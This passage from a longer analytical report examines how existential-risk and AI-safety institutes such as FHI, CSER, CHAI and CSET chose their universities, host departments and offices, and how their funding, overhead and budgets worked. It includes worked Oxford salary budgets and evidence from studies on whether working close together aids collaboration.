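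Russell already had some money for his own research and his students: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of it was already committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without a lot more. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because those grants were very competitive and a decision was many months away.

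Russell thought that the centre, if fully funded, could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant, about $1.1 million a year, would cover between half and three quarters of that first budget. The foundation recorded a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of the foundation's technical advisers.

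The centre at Berkeley could draw on senior people from other departments and universities without appointing them. Of the seven co-investigators and collaborators named in the grant, three were at Berkeley, including the psychologist Tom Griffiths. The other four were computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan who kept their jobs there.

### Georgetown: a university picked for its purpose

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is the best example of a founder choosing a university. CSET is a think tank on technology and national security, so its work extends beyond existential risk, but concern about accidents and arms races with advanced AI was a large part of its funder's motive. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. CSET's profile *Jason Matheny* lists earlier jobs at Oxford,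 Princeton, the World Bank and elsewhere, but none at Georgetown.

Explaining the choice of Georgetown in the university's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, Matheny praised the School of Foreign Service, which would house CSET, and its programmes in security studies and in science, technology and international affairs. Many Georgetown alumni worked directly in policy. The university was in Washington, and CSET's offices would be next to the Capitol. Matheny said that as a government official he had often decided which technologies to develop or prepare for with less analysis than he wanted, partly because technologists and analysts did not work near each other. These reasons fit a centre whose readers would be lawmakers and officials. Georgetown would have suited most of those readers better than a university in another city with a stronger computer science department.

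Because Georgetown published the interview, it is a poor source for which other universities Matheny considered and what Georgetown offered him. Two members of his founding team also had ties to Georgetown. Ben Buchanan was already teaching in the School of Foreign Service, and William Hannas, a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, had once been an assistant professor of Chinese at the university. Even so, Matheny moved to found CSET, and his reasons for moving concern the work he wanted it to do.

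Open Philanthropy awarded CSET its founding grant of $55 million over five years in January 2019. It was the foundation's largest grant until then, according to *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had worked for the foundation. Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run MIRI, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* bases the case for the grant mainly on Matheny and the team he had assembled. Before deciding, the foundation asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about his reputation. It warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

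So CSET already had credibility in government when it arrived, and Georgetown mainly added a suitable setting. CSET relies on organisations outside the university for its funding, and three rounds of grants brought the total to over $100 million. Matheny has since left, but the centre has stayed at Georgetown.

### Two university centres of 2026

New York State's new centre started with a $30 million gift to Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York, and $25 million from the state, both announced by Governor Kathy Hochul in January 2026. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg who earned two degrees at Binghamton in the 1970s, led the donors. Binghamton University says the private money pays for operations and the public money for capital investment, although the state has also promised some operating support.

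In its announcement, SUNY (2026) called this the first independent AI research centre at any American public university. Whether it was depends on what "independent" means, because CHAI had opened at Berkeley, also a public university, ten years earlier. When Hochul launched the centre in November, she said the stakes were too high "to simply take AI companies at their word", so the state may have meant independent of those companies.

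By then the plan was for a statewide network called the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), more than 80 scientists will stay at their home institutions and test advanced AI systems on the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project. The center will also study alignment, biosecurity and the formal verification of software. The interim directors are Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia's head of research. The choice of two leaders from elsewhere suggests that Secunda's degrees and the state's money mattered more in the choice of Binghamton than its existing strength in the subject. The location also matters less for a network, because scientists can join without moving to Binghamton.

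The University of California San Diego followed a more conventional route in October 2026, when it announced a Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence to study the alignment, evaluation and human oversight of AI agents. Fox, in *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence*, describes the centre as joining data science and computing with the arts and humanities. Like the New York centre, it focuses on AI rather than existential risk as a whole. By 2026 a university could open a centre for AI safety without asking its staff to accept any particular view about extinction.

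### Chosen or followed

| Institute | Founder's position beforehand | First donors' connection |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | Postdoc at Oxford | Martin was an Oxford graduate |
| CSER | Price about to take a Cambridge chair; Rees already there | Tallinn came through Price |
| GPI | Greaves and MacAskill in Oxford posts | Open Philanthropy's investigator had worked at FHI |
| CHAI | Professor at Berkeley | Open Philanthropy already knew Russell |
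| CSET | No earlier Georgetown post in Matheny's biography | Open Philanthropy backed Matheny and his team |
| New York centre | Interim directors from Cornell Tech and Columbia | Secunda was a Binghamton graduate |

In most of these cases, nobody compared several universities and picked the best. The founder's job determined the university for FHI, GPI and CHAI, and largely for CSER. A graduate's gift and state policy determined it for the New York centre. Only CSET's university seems to have been chosen deliberately. Founders often give good reasons for their location, but several would have given similar reasons for any famous university that employed them.

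Founding an institute where the founder already works can still be sensible. A professor there already knows the people who approve things, and has an office and students from the first day. Searching for another university would take time, and a professor who moved would have to build up that knowledge again. CSET could consider several universities because it had a very large grant and a director who was leaving government anyway. Bostrom had neither advantage in 2005, but he was already at Oxford, which was a very good place for an institute.

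### The department or school that hosts it

Founders seem to have given less thought to the host department or faculty than to the university, though it has more control over daily work. FHI was placed in the Faculty of Philosophy because Bostrom held a post there. It spent its early years at the Uehiro Centre, a supportive practical ethics group, and Heather Bradshaw-Martin, a member of the centre, helped set it up. This arrangement was convenient for a three-year project with a handful of researchers, but it caused difficulties later, when FHI wanted to hire people whom a philosophy faculty would not normally employ.

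In a single-discipline faculty, members of that discipline largely control appointments. Sandberg recalls that the panels for some of FHI's research jobs included faculty members from outside the institute, and that this pushed FHI towards candidates whose work ordinary academics could understand. This was a reasonable test for philosophers, but computer scientists and biologists had to satisfy people who could not easily judge their work.

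The problem was worse for senior posts. Sandberg blames a rigid administrative structure for FHI's trouble in filling these from other disciplines, but does not explain how it caused the trouble. The structure suggests a likely explanation. If FHI had wanted to appoint a professor of computer science, the Faculty of Philosophy would have had to take responsibility for a colleague who could not teach its students, and whose salary might become a problem when the grant ended. Oxford's computer scientists could have judged the candidate, but would have gained little from a professor who spent every day at FHI. A joint post would have needed both to agree. A junior researcher on a two-year contract raised fewer of these concerns because the commitment was short.

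There were exceptions, including Drexler and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who joined in 2017 and built up FHI's AI governance programme. The programme became FHI's largest team before it left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions. But an institute that wanted to cover biology, computing and politics could not rely on exceptions.

A cross-disciplinary school avoids part of this problem because no single subject controls it. Sandberg writes that the Oxford Martin School removed many of the barriers between Oxford's faculties and colleges. In 2011 it began a programme on the impacts of future technology, in which FHI took part. The economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne used the programme to estimate how many jobs computers could take over. When that work outgrew the programme, the School gave it one of its own. But the School funded FHI while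 the Faculty remained its host, so the School's openness to other disciplines did not extend to FHI's appointments. Under its director, Ian Goldin, the School also required institutes to answer the question "so what?" as well as do excellent research.

A broad school can host a centre whose staff come from varied careers, as Georgetown's School of Foreign Service did with CSET. The school's subject is international affairs, which includes politics, history, economics and languages. CSET's first team included former CIA and Pentagon officials, a data scientist from a large philanthropy, and a judge who had led the federal appeals court for the armed forces. Several had never followed an ordinary academic career. The comparison with FHI is not quite fair, because most of these people held posts at the centre rather than professorships, and a security think tank suited the school. But FHI struggled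 to hire people with unusual backgrounds even for research jobs.

An Oxford college could also have hosted FHI. Each college chooses its own fellows, so one could have hired a senior computer scientist without asking the Faculty of Philosophy. But it would also have had to manage the grants and bear the risk of redundancies itself. That is a lot to ask of a small body whose main concern is its students, and it may be why colleges lent FHI rooms for conferences but never housed it. FHI tried to change host only late in its life.

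The last option is a separate institute that answers directly to the university or to a large division of it. Cambridge came close to this in 2023, when it brought CSER and the Leverhulme Centre together in the Institute for Technology and Humanity. A separate institute can advertise posts in its own subject, and its director has more say over who gets them. But it needs administrators, which a group of ten can rarely afford, and it usually has to convince a university committee that it will still exist in ten years. Senior academics may also hesitate to leave a department for an institute without permanent funding.

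CHAI and the New York centre avoided that last difficulty by letting researchers stay in their own departments. Griffiths did not need Berkeley's computer scientists to approve him as a professor, because its psychologists already had. The 80 scientists in New York will likewise keep their own departments. But such a centre gets only part of each person's time, and can do little to keep them if their interests change. FHI's researchers shared offices and whiteboards, and one member, quoted by Sandberg, thought that nobody could copy the institute without the right people and a particular intellectual culture. Oxford would have found a network of part-time professors easier to house, but it would have been a different kind of institute.

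## Being near other research groups and funders

FHI spent most of its life in Littlegate House, an office building on St Ebbe's Street in Oxford that housed several small university centres. Its closest neighbour there was the Uehiro Centre, and the two groups worked together on more than the ENHANCE project. In 2008 Savulescu and Sandberg published a paper on whether drugs could strengthen a marriage, and Sandberg and Uehiro researchers continued to publish papers on the medicine of love until at least 2015.

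Around 2011 FHI moved downstairs into larger rooms, and Sandberg asked for more whiteboards. The whiteboards lined the central room, where staff left the most interesting notes up for days or weeks. The kitchen had space for about six people, but more than a dozen usually squeezed in for lunch, according to the chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025).

Bostrom and Sandberg were also housemates. They lodged with the influential moral philosopher Derek Parfit, and Bostrom collected the rent from the other lodgers. Parfit's work helped inspire longtermism, but there is little evidence that FHI got its ideas from conversations at his house. Ough's stories from the house are about domestic life, such as the cubbyhole where Parfit slept and a mouse that the philosophers failed to trap. "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's argument that preventing extinction matters more than hastening progress, was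 published in 2003, more than two years before Sandberg moved in.

Effective altruism began among people who lived and worked nearby. In 2009 someone introduced Toby Ord to Will MacAskill, then a graduate student named Will Crouch. They met and talked for five hours about giving, and later founded Giving What We Can. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, registered as a charity in November 2012, according to Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*.

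Outsiders could not easily tell which organisations belonged to the University and which to the effective altruism movement. CEA was a separate charity, but its profile on the recruitment site CharityJob, *Centre for Effective Altruism*, placed its offices "in the University of Oxford". FHI and CEA also jointly ran the Global Priorities Project, which studied how to set priorities in policy. A workshop the project organised with Finland's foreign ministry led to a 2017 report on diplomacy and existential risk.

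### Trajan House

By 2019 FHI was putting desks wherever they would fit. GPI was in Littlegate House too, and the University planned to move both institutes to Trajan House, a former school on Mill Street. The University would lease about half the building and CEA the rest. The University of Oxford's estates department said in its announcement, *Trajan House*, that the move would give the institutes space to expand and a chance to work more closely together.

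Open Philanthropy gave the University and CEA a total of $776,271 for the new office. It later gave Effective Ventures another £1.5 million for FHI's space. Effective Ventures was the new name of the charity that CEA had registered in 2012.

FHI moved in during the pandemic and was using the new offices by May 2021. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, also had offices there, as did the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had just left FHI. Sandberg writes that one of the main purposes of the lunch room was to make people from different organisations mix. However, University rules still applied to University staff and prevented FHI's researchers from using the nap room.

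The extra space came too late, because Oxford had frozen FHI's hiring in 2020 and by June 2022 the institute had shrunk back to its 2017 size. Unopened boxes sat in the new rooms for months, and senior staff came in less often than they had at Littlegate House.

The building has outlasted both institutes. CEA has run it since August 2025 and wants three to five more organisations to join, according to *Trajan House current goals and updates*, a post by the project's manager. The main tenants are CEA and Forethought, a nonprofit that had hired MacAskill and some former FHI staff by 2025. The building also has space for people who work for Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which have both funded institutes for existential risk, so researchers there can have lunch with potential funders.

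### Wytham Abbey

In April 2022 Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a venue for workshops and retreats. The money came from a £17 million Open Philanthropy grant, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). The house was meant to save on venue hire and make it easier to bring people together for several days. In 2023 one research group held a retreat there for specialists in AI alignment and in active inference, a theory of how brains work.

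Max Daniel, who evaluated the project for Open Philanthropy, recommended that the foundation stop funding it and that Effective Ventures sell the house. He considered the money the house saved on events that would have happened anyway, the additional events it made possible, and the chance that people had better conversations there. These benefits would easily have justified the running costs by the foundation's standards of early 2022. But the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that November left the field with much less money, and the foundation raised its standards.

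Effective Ventures completed the sale in November 2025 for £5.95 million. The loss was smaller than the difference between this price and the £17 million, because the £17 million was also meant to help run the venue, but holding workshops there for two years was still very expensive.

An ordinary office can also be expensive. Open Philanthropy recommended $8,875,000 for CEA to refurbish an office in Harvard Square and lease it for five years. The office was meant to hold about fifty people, so the grant comes to about $35,500 per person per year.

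### Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area

CSER developed mainly alongside other parts of its university, such as the humanities centre that first hosted it and the Leverhulme Centre. This probably gave its staff more everyday contact with academics outside the field than FHI's staff had in Trajan House.

Researchers in Cambridge had to travel to meet those in Oxford. According to Sandberg, Ó hÉigeartaigh was the only person known to be able to work on the bus between the two cities. But people did make the trip. In September 2019, Shahar Avin of CSER went to FHI to lead a session that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a game about how competition over advanced AI might unfold.

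In the Bay Area, CHAI and MIRI are in Berkeley, while Coefficient Giving, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters across the bay in San Francisco. Someone working on AI safety there can switch between jobs at a university, a nonprofit, a foundation and a company without moving house. The disadvantage for a university institute is that its staff have well-paid alternatives nearby. Even so, Tsimerman chose the area for his institute, and after FHI closed, someone proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley.

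The Bay Area's main advantage is in AI. An institute that also studies pandemics or nuclear war has less reason to be there, and one that hopes to advise the British government has a good reason to stay in England.

### Conversations, careers and grants

An institute in a cluster can benefit from unplanned conversations, from people changing jobs within the cluster, and from funders who know the researchers personally. Of these, only the conversations depend much on sharing a building.

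Sandberg told Ough that he often stood in FHI's offices in a dripping raincoat because someone had started explaining an idea before he could reach his desk. Most such conversations leave no record, but some had results. Sandberg and Peter Eckersley, a research associate of FHI, started the AI Objectives Institute, a separate organisation, while putting off work on a joint paper. FHI also dropped a logo it had liked, a simple human silhouette, after the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards remarked that it looked like the sign on a men's room door.

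Job changes are better documented. *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a 2014 report for FHI, had seven authors. Beckstead went to Open Philanthropy, Ó hÉigeartaigh to CSER and MacAskill to GPI, while Bowerman became FHI's assistant director. Owen Cotton-Barratt ran FHI's programme for young researchers and later sought the money for Wytham Abbey. Bostrom and Ord stayed at FHI until it closed. Anyone who knew all seven in 2014 would later have had a contact at most of the field's important organisations.

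This helps a new institute because an employer takes less of a risk on a former colleague. But it does not require people to keep working in the same building. Beckstead and Ó hÉigeartaigh's old colleagues could still contact them after they left Littlegate House.

Funders also learned about institutes through personal contact. James Martin attended FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where he could watch the researchers he funded argue with outside experts. Open Philanthropy had a former insider, Beckstead, to assess GPI. A foundation without such a person would have had to rely on references and publications, and a new institute has few of either.

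Knowing a grantmaker does not guarantee a grant. Max Daniel had written a paper on preventing human extinction with Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg, and he still recommended closing Cotton-Barratt's project. But people who have never met a grantmaker are at a disadvantage, even when nobody intends it, because they have to explain in their proposals what a grantmaker who had worked with them would already know.

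### Testing whether nearness matters

Sandberg likes to compare groups such as FHI, on a smaller scale, with the cafés of 1920s Vienna, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and wartime Los Alamos. These examples cannot show that working close together makes people more creative, because all three places drew people who were already exceptional. The same problem applies to Oxford, where Bostrom and Savulescu were both interested in human enhancement before their groups shared an office and might have produced their joint work without sharing one.

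A test requires people who become neighbours for reasons unrelated to their work. Catalini (2017), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, found such a case at the Jussieu campus in Paris. Removing asbestos from the buildings there limited where laboratories could go, so some ended up side by side and others apart without choosing to.

Catalini distinguishes two obstacles to joint research. Search costs are the time and effort of finding out who would be worth working with, and execution costs are the effort of doing the work once two groups have agreed to collaborate. The Paris evidence fits the view that search costs are a major obstacle. Catalini concludes that they affect who works with whom, while execution costs affect the quality of the results. Bringing laboratories together and moving them apart had opposite effects on quality.

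The other test was a randomised experiment at Harvard Medical School. The school and its 17 affiliated hospitals and research institutes employ 11,000 faculty members, according to the World Bank, so most of them can never have met. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues used a competition for research grants. They randomly assigned researchers to 90-minute sessions to share information about their work, then checked which pairs applied for a grant together.

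Innovation Growth Lab's *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* reports that meeting at a session raised two researchers' chance of applying together by 75%, from 0.16% to 0.28%. That is about one extra application for every 830 pairs. The effect was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital or clinical area.

If forty people from an institute spent an afternoon with sixty people from nearby organisations, they would form 2,400 pairs. At the Harvard rate, the afternoon would lead to about three extra joint applications, a good return for the small cost of hosting it.

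The real number could be higher or lower. Two existential risk researchers have more in common than two randomly chosen medical researchers, so they are more likely to find a joint project. But they also read the same forums and attend the same conferences, so they often know about each other's work already and gain less from an introduction. The staff of FHI and GPI had already shared a building before they moved to Trajan House, so the move mostly made it easier for them to meet people at the charities.

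The Harvard sessions also helped most when both researchers had the same specialisation. This is discouraging for institutes that hope sharing a lunch room will lead philosophers and biologists to work together. Researchers from different disciplines may need something beyond an introduction, such as a shared problem or a few months on the same project.

Neither study measured new ideas about neglected questions, which were what FHI most wanted to produce. The Harvard experiment counted grant applications, and an idea that changes how people think about a risk may never appear in one. The studies also don't show how much it helps to have former colleagues at other organisations or a funder in the same building.

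These studies do suggest that an institute can get some of the benefit without an expensive lease. The Harvard researchers met only once, for an hour and a half, at an organised session. Catalini mentions joint meetings and conferences as ways to recreate the benefits of being in one place, and FHI and CSER worked together in roughly this way. A shared building makes more sense for people who already have a joint project, because it makes the daily work easier.

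### What nearness costs

People who work side by side can come to share unexamined assumptions. Sandberg writes that effective altruism influenced how FHI chose its topics, because the institute looked for questions where its own work would make the most difference. The method is sensible, but if everyone in the building uses it, they may all overlook the same questions.

Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, thinks much of the institute's work was poor and possibly harmful. She told Ough that researchers should not divide existential risk into separate topics such as AI, pandemics and climate change. She would instead study how institutions and incentives raise overall risk. Under her approach, a researcher worried about pandemics would study both better masks and why factory farming continues to create new diseases. FHI usually answered that such work is worthwhile but unlikely to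 produce quick results, especially from a small institute.

Cremer's criticism of FHI would apply wherever the institute had its offices, but nearby researchers who divided up the subject in the same way were unlikely to raise it. Funders who shared that approach were also unlikely to do so. A grant from someone who learned the subject at FHI is weaker evidence that FHI's work is good than a grant from a stranger.

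Organisations that share a building or a donor can also damage each other's reputations. Critics called Wytham Abbey a castle, and it became a symbol of hypocrisy in a movement known for frugal giving. Alexander Berger, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when it made the grant to buy the abbey, later regretted not objecting. He wrote that the purchase had harmed uninvolved people and organisations. The collapse of FTX did more damage. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been planning large donations to the field. So many people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, were flying to see him in the Bahamas in the summer of 2022 that his disgrace was bound to affect the institute.

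Researchers who spend time with allies have less time for the academics who host them. Ough thinks that moving in with effective altruist organisations made intellectual sense for FHI but may have hurt its relations with Oxford. A former CEA employee told him that the University and the Faculty had rarely shown much interest or pride in the movement. The employee suspected a personal grudge, but that is only one side's guess. Open Philanthropy funds the magazine that published Ough's article, so his doubts about the move do not come from a hostile source.

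The move to Trajan House cannot have started FHI's troubles. FHI staff say that relations with the Faculty worsened from 2018, and the hiring freeze came before they had settled into the building. The University itself had leased its half of the building specifically for FHI and GPI. GPI worked there alongside the same charities and outlived FHI by more than a year, so having those neighbours was not enough by itself to close an institute.

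The move may still have made FHI's relationship with the Faculty harder to repair. FHI had not shared a building with most of the Faculty until then either, but its offices in Littlegate House were close to the Uehiro Centre, whose philosophers belonged to the Faculty and liked FHI's work. After 2021, FHI's staff no longer met these philosophers in the corridor. The people they now met at lunch mostly agreed with them already and had no say in how the Faculty treated FHI.

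## Funding the institute

FHI got most of its money from James Martin in its first ten years. Other donors began giving after *Superintelligence* was published, and by 2018 they had pledged more than the institute ever managed to spend. The sums below come from Sandberg.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
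| A private donor, for the same programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Individual donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3m |

The first Martin grant and its extensions come to about £186,000 a year. The first five rows add up to a little over £4m, and the 2018 gift was about three times that total.

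Sandberg also attributes 60% of the funding for 2005–2016 to the Martin School and 20% each to Amlin and private donors. This breakdown fits the first five rows but leaves out the Future of Life Institute's money and whatever FHI received from the European Union for ENHANCE. FHI shared that project with the Uehiro Centre, so some of the grant may not have passed through FHI's accounts.

The Oxford Martin School says on its page about FHI that its direct funding ended in 2012, but its *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives the end date as 2015. Sandberg's figures suggest that both dates could be roughly right, since the first grant ended in 2012 and the technology programme kept paying for about two more years.

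The 2018 gift from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy totalled £13.3m. They committed £6m at the start and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff. More than half of the gift therefore depended on FHI's ability to hire, and a large part of it stayed unspent, mainly because the Faculty froze hiring in 2020.

### A budget for a director and three researchers

A team the size of FHI's first one would cost a good deal more at Oxford in 2026–27 than its members' salaries.

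A postdoctoral researcher usually starts on grade 7, whose lowest point was £37,694 in the University of Oxford's *Salary Scales* for 2025–26. The university's *Pay awards* page lists a 2% rise from August 2026, which brings that salary to £38,448, and a flat local supplement of £1,730. A researcher at the lowest point therefore earns £40,178.

On top of the salary, the University pays national insurance, a payroll tax, at 15% of everything above £5,000 (£5,277) and a pension contribution of 14.5% (£5,826), according to the University of Oxford's *Budget Assumptions 2026/27* (2026). An apprenticeship levy adds £201, bringing the total to £51,482, or 28% more than the salary. The same calculation gives £85,840 for a director on the lowest point of grade 10.

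| Item | Cost in 2026–27 |
|---|---|
| Director | £85,840 |
| Three postdocs | £154,446 |
| Travel, visitors and events (assumed) | £20,000 |
| Total direct costs | £260,286 |
| Overhead at 10% of direct costs | £26,029 |
| Price to a donor who pays 10% overhead | £286,315 |

This is close to the cheapest version. A professor as director would cost about £108,000, and a full-time junior administrator another £46,500. Staff also move up the pay scale automatically each year, so at 2025–26 rates a postdoc who cost £50,501 in the first year would cost £54,882 in the fourth, before any general pay rise.

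The institute doesn't set the general pay rise, because universities and unions negotiate it nationally. According to *2026-27 New JNCHES pay round* (2026), a page by the employers' association UCEA, employers first offered 1.5% this year and settled on 2% only in October. Anyone writing a five-year budget has to guess four or five such figures.

An institute with an American donor may also have to guess the exchange rate when it budgets. Oxford told its departments to assume $1.26 to the pound in 2025–26 and $1.33 in 2026–27. A $1m grant instalment was worth about £794,000 at the first rate and £752,000 at the second, a difference that would cover most of the cost of employing a postdoc for a year.

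FHI's £186,000 a year would cover only about three quarters of the pay in this budget. But British consumer prices have risen by about 60% since 2009, the middle of that first grant, so the sum would be worth about £300,000 now, slightly more than the team would cost with 10% overhead. Martin's money was therefore roughly enough to run FHI as it was. It left almost nothing for an administrator, a conference or a fourth researcher, which explains why FHI sought other grants almost at once.

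In a sample budget for a fellowship scheme in its medical division, the University of Oxford (2026) allows £74,310 for a doctoral student in 2029–30, including £39,783 for fees and £10,000 for research expenses. A philosophy student would need less for research, but could still cost a donor more than a junior postdoc, because part of the money goes back to the university and the college as fees.

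### Indirect costs

Indirect costs, or overhead, are the costs of the university facilities and services that support a project. British universities divide them into two categories. Research Councils UK defined the first, estates costs, as covering buildings, maintenance, utilities, cleaning and security. The second, indirect costs in the narrow sense, covers the personnel and finance offices, the library, central computing and similar services. Universities calculate a rate per full-time researcher for each category and add both charges to a project's direct costs to get its full economic cost.

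UKRI, which oversees the UK's research councils, gives the range across British universities on its *Funding assurance programme* page. For 2025–26, the indirect rate per researcher was £57,503 at the lower quartile and £68,839 at the upper quartile. The estates rate for researchers without a laboratory was between £7,328 and £11,707. For four researchers, these two charges would add between £259,000 and £322,000 a year, bringing the small institute's full economic cost to between £520,000 and £582,000, at least twice its direct costs.

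These rates do not depend on seniority, so a new postdoc brings in as much overhead as a professor. That overhead is more than the University spends on the postdoc's pay.

Most funders of academic research do not pay its full economic cost. According to the University of Cambridge's 2019 *Briefing note* on overheads, research councils pay 80% of that cost, the European Research Council pays the direct costs plus 25%, and charities pay the direct costs plus whatever overhead their own terms allow.

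Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits a university's overhead to 10% of direct costs, so a grant that covers $100 of direct costs can include at most $10 of overhead, for a total of $110. The university cannot charge overhead on any part of the grant that it passes to another organisation.

Here is what these rules would mean for the same four people.

| Funder | Pays each year | Leaves the university to find |
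|---|---|---|
| UK research council | £416,000–£466,000 | £104,000–£116,000 |
| European Research Council | £325,000 | £194,000–£257,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | £286,000 | £233,000–£296,000 |

On paper, then, the donor most interested in existential risk also leaves the host with the largest bill. The figures in the last column overstate the real loss because they are averages, and Oxford would not build a new library or hire another finance director for four more philosophers. If there are already empty rooms for them, the extra cost is far below £260,000.

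But some of the extra cost is real, because staff have to process the contracts and payments. At Cambridge the central university keeps 80% of the overhead from a charity's grant and gives the department 20%. On this budget the department's share would be about £5,200 a year, enough to employ a junior administrator for roughly half a day a week. Oxford has its own rules for dividing overhead, but if its split was similar, FHI's grants did little to expand the office that had to handle them.

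The head of a department also carries some of the risk. Under the Cambridge rules, the head decides whether an application should go ahead, and the department must make up the difference if the funder does not cover even the direct costs.

A donor has decent reasons for a low cap on overhead. Overhead is hard to check from outside, and a foundation that pays 60% overhead has less left for research that nobody else will fund. A donor can also pay for administration openly by making an administrator a direct cost of the grant, as Open Philanthropy did with GPI's two operations staff. This helps the institute more than its host university, because somebody in the faculty or the central offices still has to approve the forms the new administrator fills in.

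Some universities now refuse such low rates. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences asks foundations for a rate of at least 15% under the pilot rules in its *Indirect Costs*, in force since November 2025. If a funder's limit is lower, the researcher has to recover the difference another way, for example by charging part of a professor's normal salary to the grant. The funder may then pay about the same amount under a different heading.

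The British state gives universities a charity support fund to top up research grants from charities that pay little overhead. UKRI's *2026 to 2027 grant data tables* show £37.3m of it for Oxford. A private gift from an American foundation may well not count towards a university's allocation. UKRI is also pressing universities to stop asking funders for less than their research costs, and published a statement on the subject in July 2026. A head of department who hears this from the university's central administration has a new reason to hesitate over an institute whose main donor pays 10% overhead.

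### Grants that came with a subject

When FHI took money for a particular subject, it had to spend time on that subject. How much this took away from its other work varied widely between grants.

ENHANCE is the best-known case but not the clearest. By about 2010 the institute had concluded that the ethics of enhancement would probably matter much less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI, and most of its members moved on. But Bostrom and Sandberg had cared about enhancement long before the EU funded them, and would probably have written some of the project's papers anyway.

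Amlin is better evidence, because nobody would have founded FHI to study reinsurance. Reinsurers insure insurance companies, and they rely on a few complicated models of hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters. Amlin wanted to know whether this reliance was itself dangerous. If twenty insurers set their prices with the same model and it underestimates storm damage, all twenty will run short of money after the same storm. The financial crisis of 2007–8 had made that kind of shared mistake easy to imagine.

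FHI's researchers studied how such errors survive. People tend to check a model more carefully when its results surprise them, so they correct the mistakes that produce odd results and leave in those that produce expected ones. The model then drifts towards what its users already believed. The project also studied underwriters' biases and ways for the industry to use more varied models, and in 2015 it produced a scoring system for systemic risk.

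Sandberg calls this work useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another group at Oxford. Sandberg, Nick Beckstead and Stuart Armstrong wrote a report for Amlin in 2014, although Armstrong was one of the two people FHI had hired to do technical work on AI safety. This was a large diversion for a group of that size. But Amlin paid more per year than Martin's first grant had, and the idea did not come entirely from outside, since an FHI research associate had already been trying to bring scientists and insurers together.

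A grant restricted to one subject does less harm when the subject is broad. The Martin School's technology programme was meant to study long-range technological change and its effects on society, which included a good part of what Bostrom already wanted to do. The programme also brought in Vincent Müller, a philosopher whom Sandberg credits with much of the success of FHI's AI conferences, and produced a study of job automation that no one had originally planned.

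In 2013 the European Research Council turned down a joint bid by CSER and FHI for a new science of existential risk. Its later €2m grant was for a narrower question, how to make decisions under deep uncertainty better than the precautionary principle allows. (The principle, roughly, is to avoid an action that might cause serious harm even if the evidence is incomplete.) A panel could recognise uncertainty and precaution as a research topic with an existing literature, and FHI could study risks from new technology under that title. Applicants to public funders may do better to propose one such question than a new field.

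FHI attributed its scattered early output to a shortage of unrestricted money and the lack of any guarantee of future funding. Sandberg quotes someone at the institute complaining of having to "chase academic funding pots". Both problems matter, because a researcher whose contract ends in eighteen months will look for the next grant even if the current one has no conditions.

### Why long money beat large money

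Sandberg concludes from FHI's history that having long-term funding with few restrictions on topic matters more than having a lot of it. He argues that FHI was good at writing about subjects before they were fashionable and continuing until other people became interested. This work takes years, and nobody can name the useful topics in advance, so an institute most needs to stay open and be free to change direction.

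*Superintelligence* began as a chapter of another book and outgrew it, which shows why the freedom to change projects matters. Someone with a grant for the original book would have had to ask the funder for permission to switch, or deliver a book that already seemed less important than one of its chapters.

The 2018 gift shows how restrictions can make a large sum worth less than it seems. At the costs in the worked budget, £13.3m would pay for a director and three researchers for 46 years, even if it earned no interest. FHI could not use the money that way because it was meant for expansion. It covered the Research Scholars Programme only until 2021, and the later part depended on new hires, so the gift lost nearly all its value once FHI could no longer recruit.

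Sandberg also describes this funding as "generous and unrestricted", although the Oxford Martin School's announcement mentions earmarked sums for recruitment, a named programme and up to eight doctoral scholarships. Both descriptions make sense if the foundation let FHI choose its research but not whether to hire or save the money.

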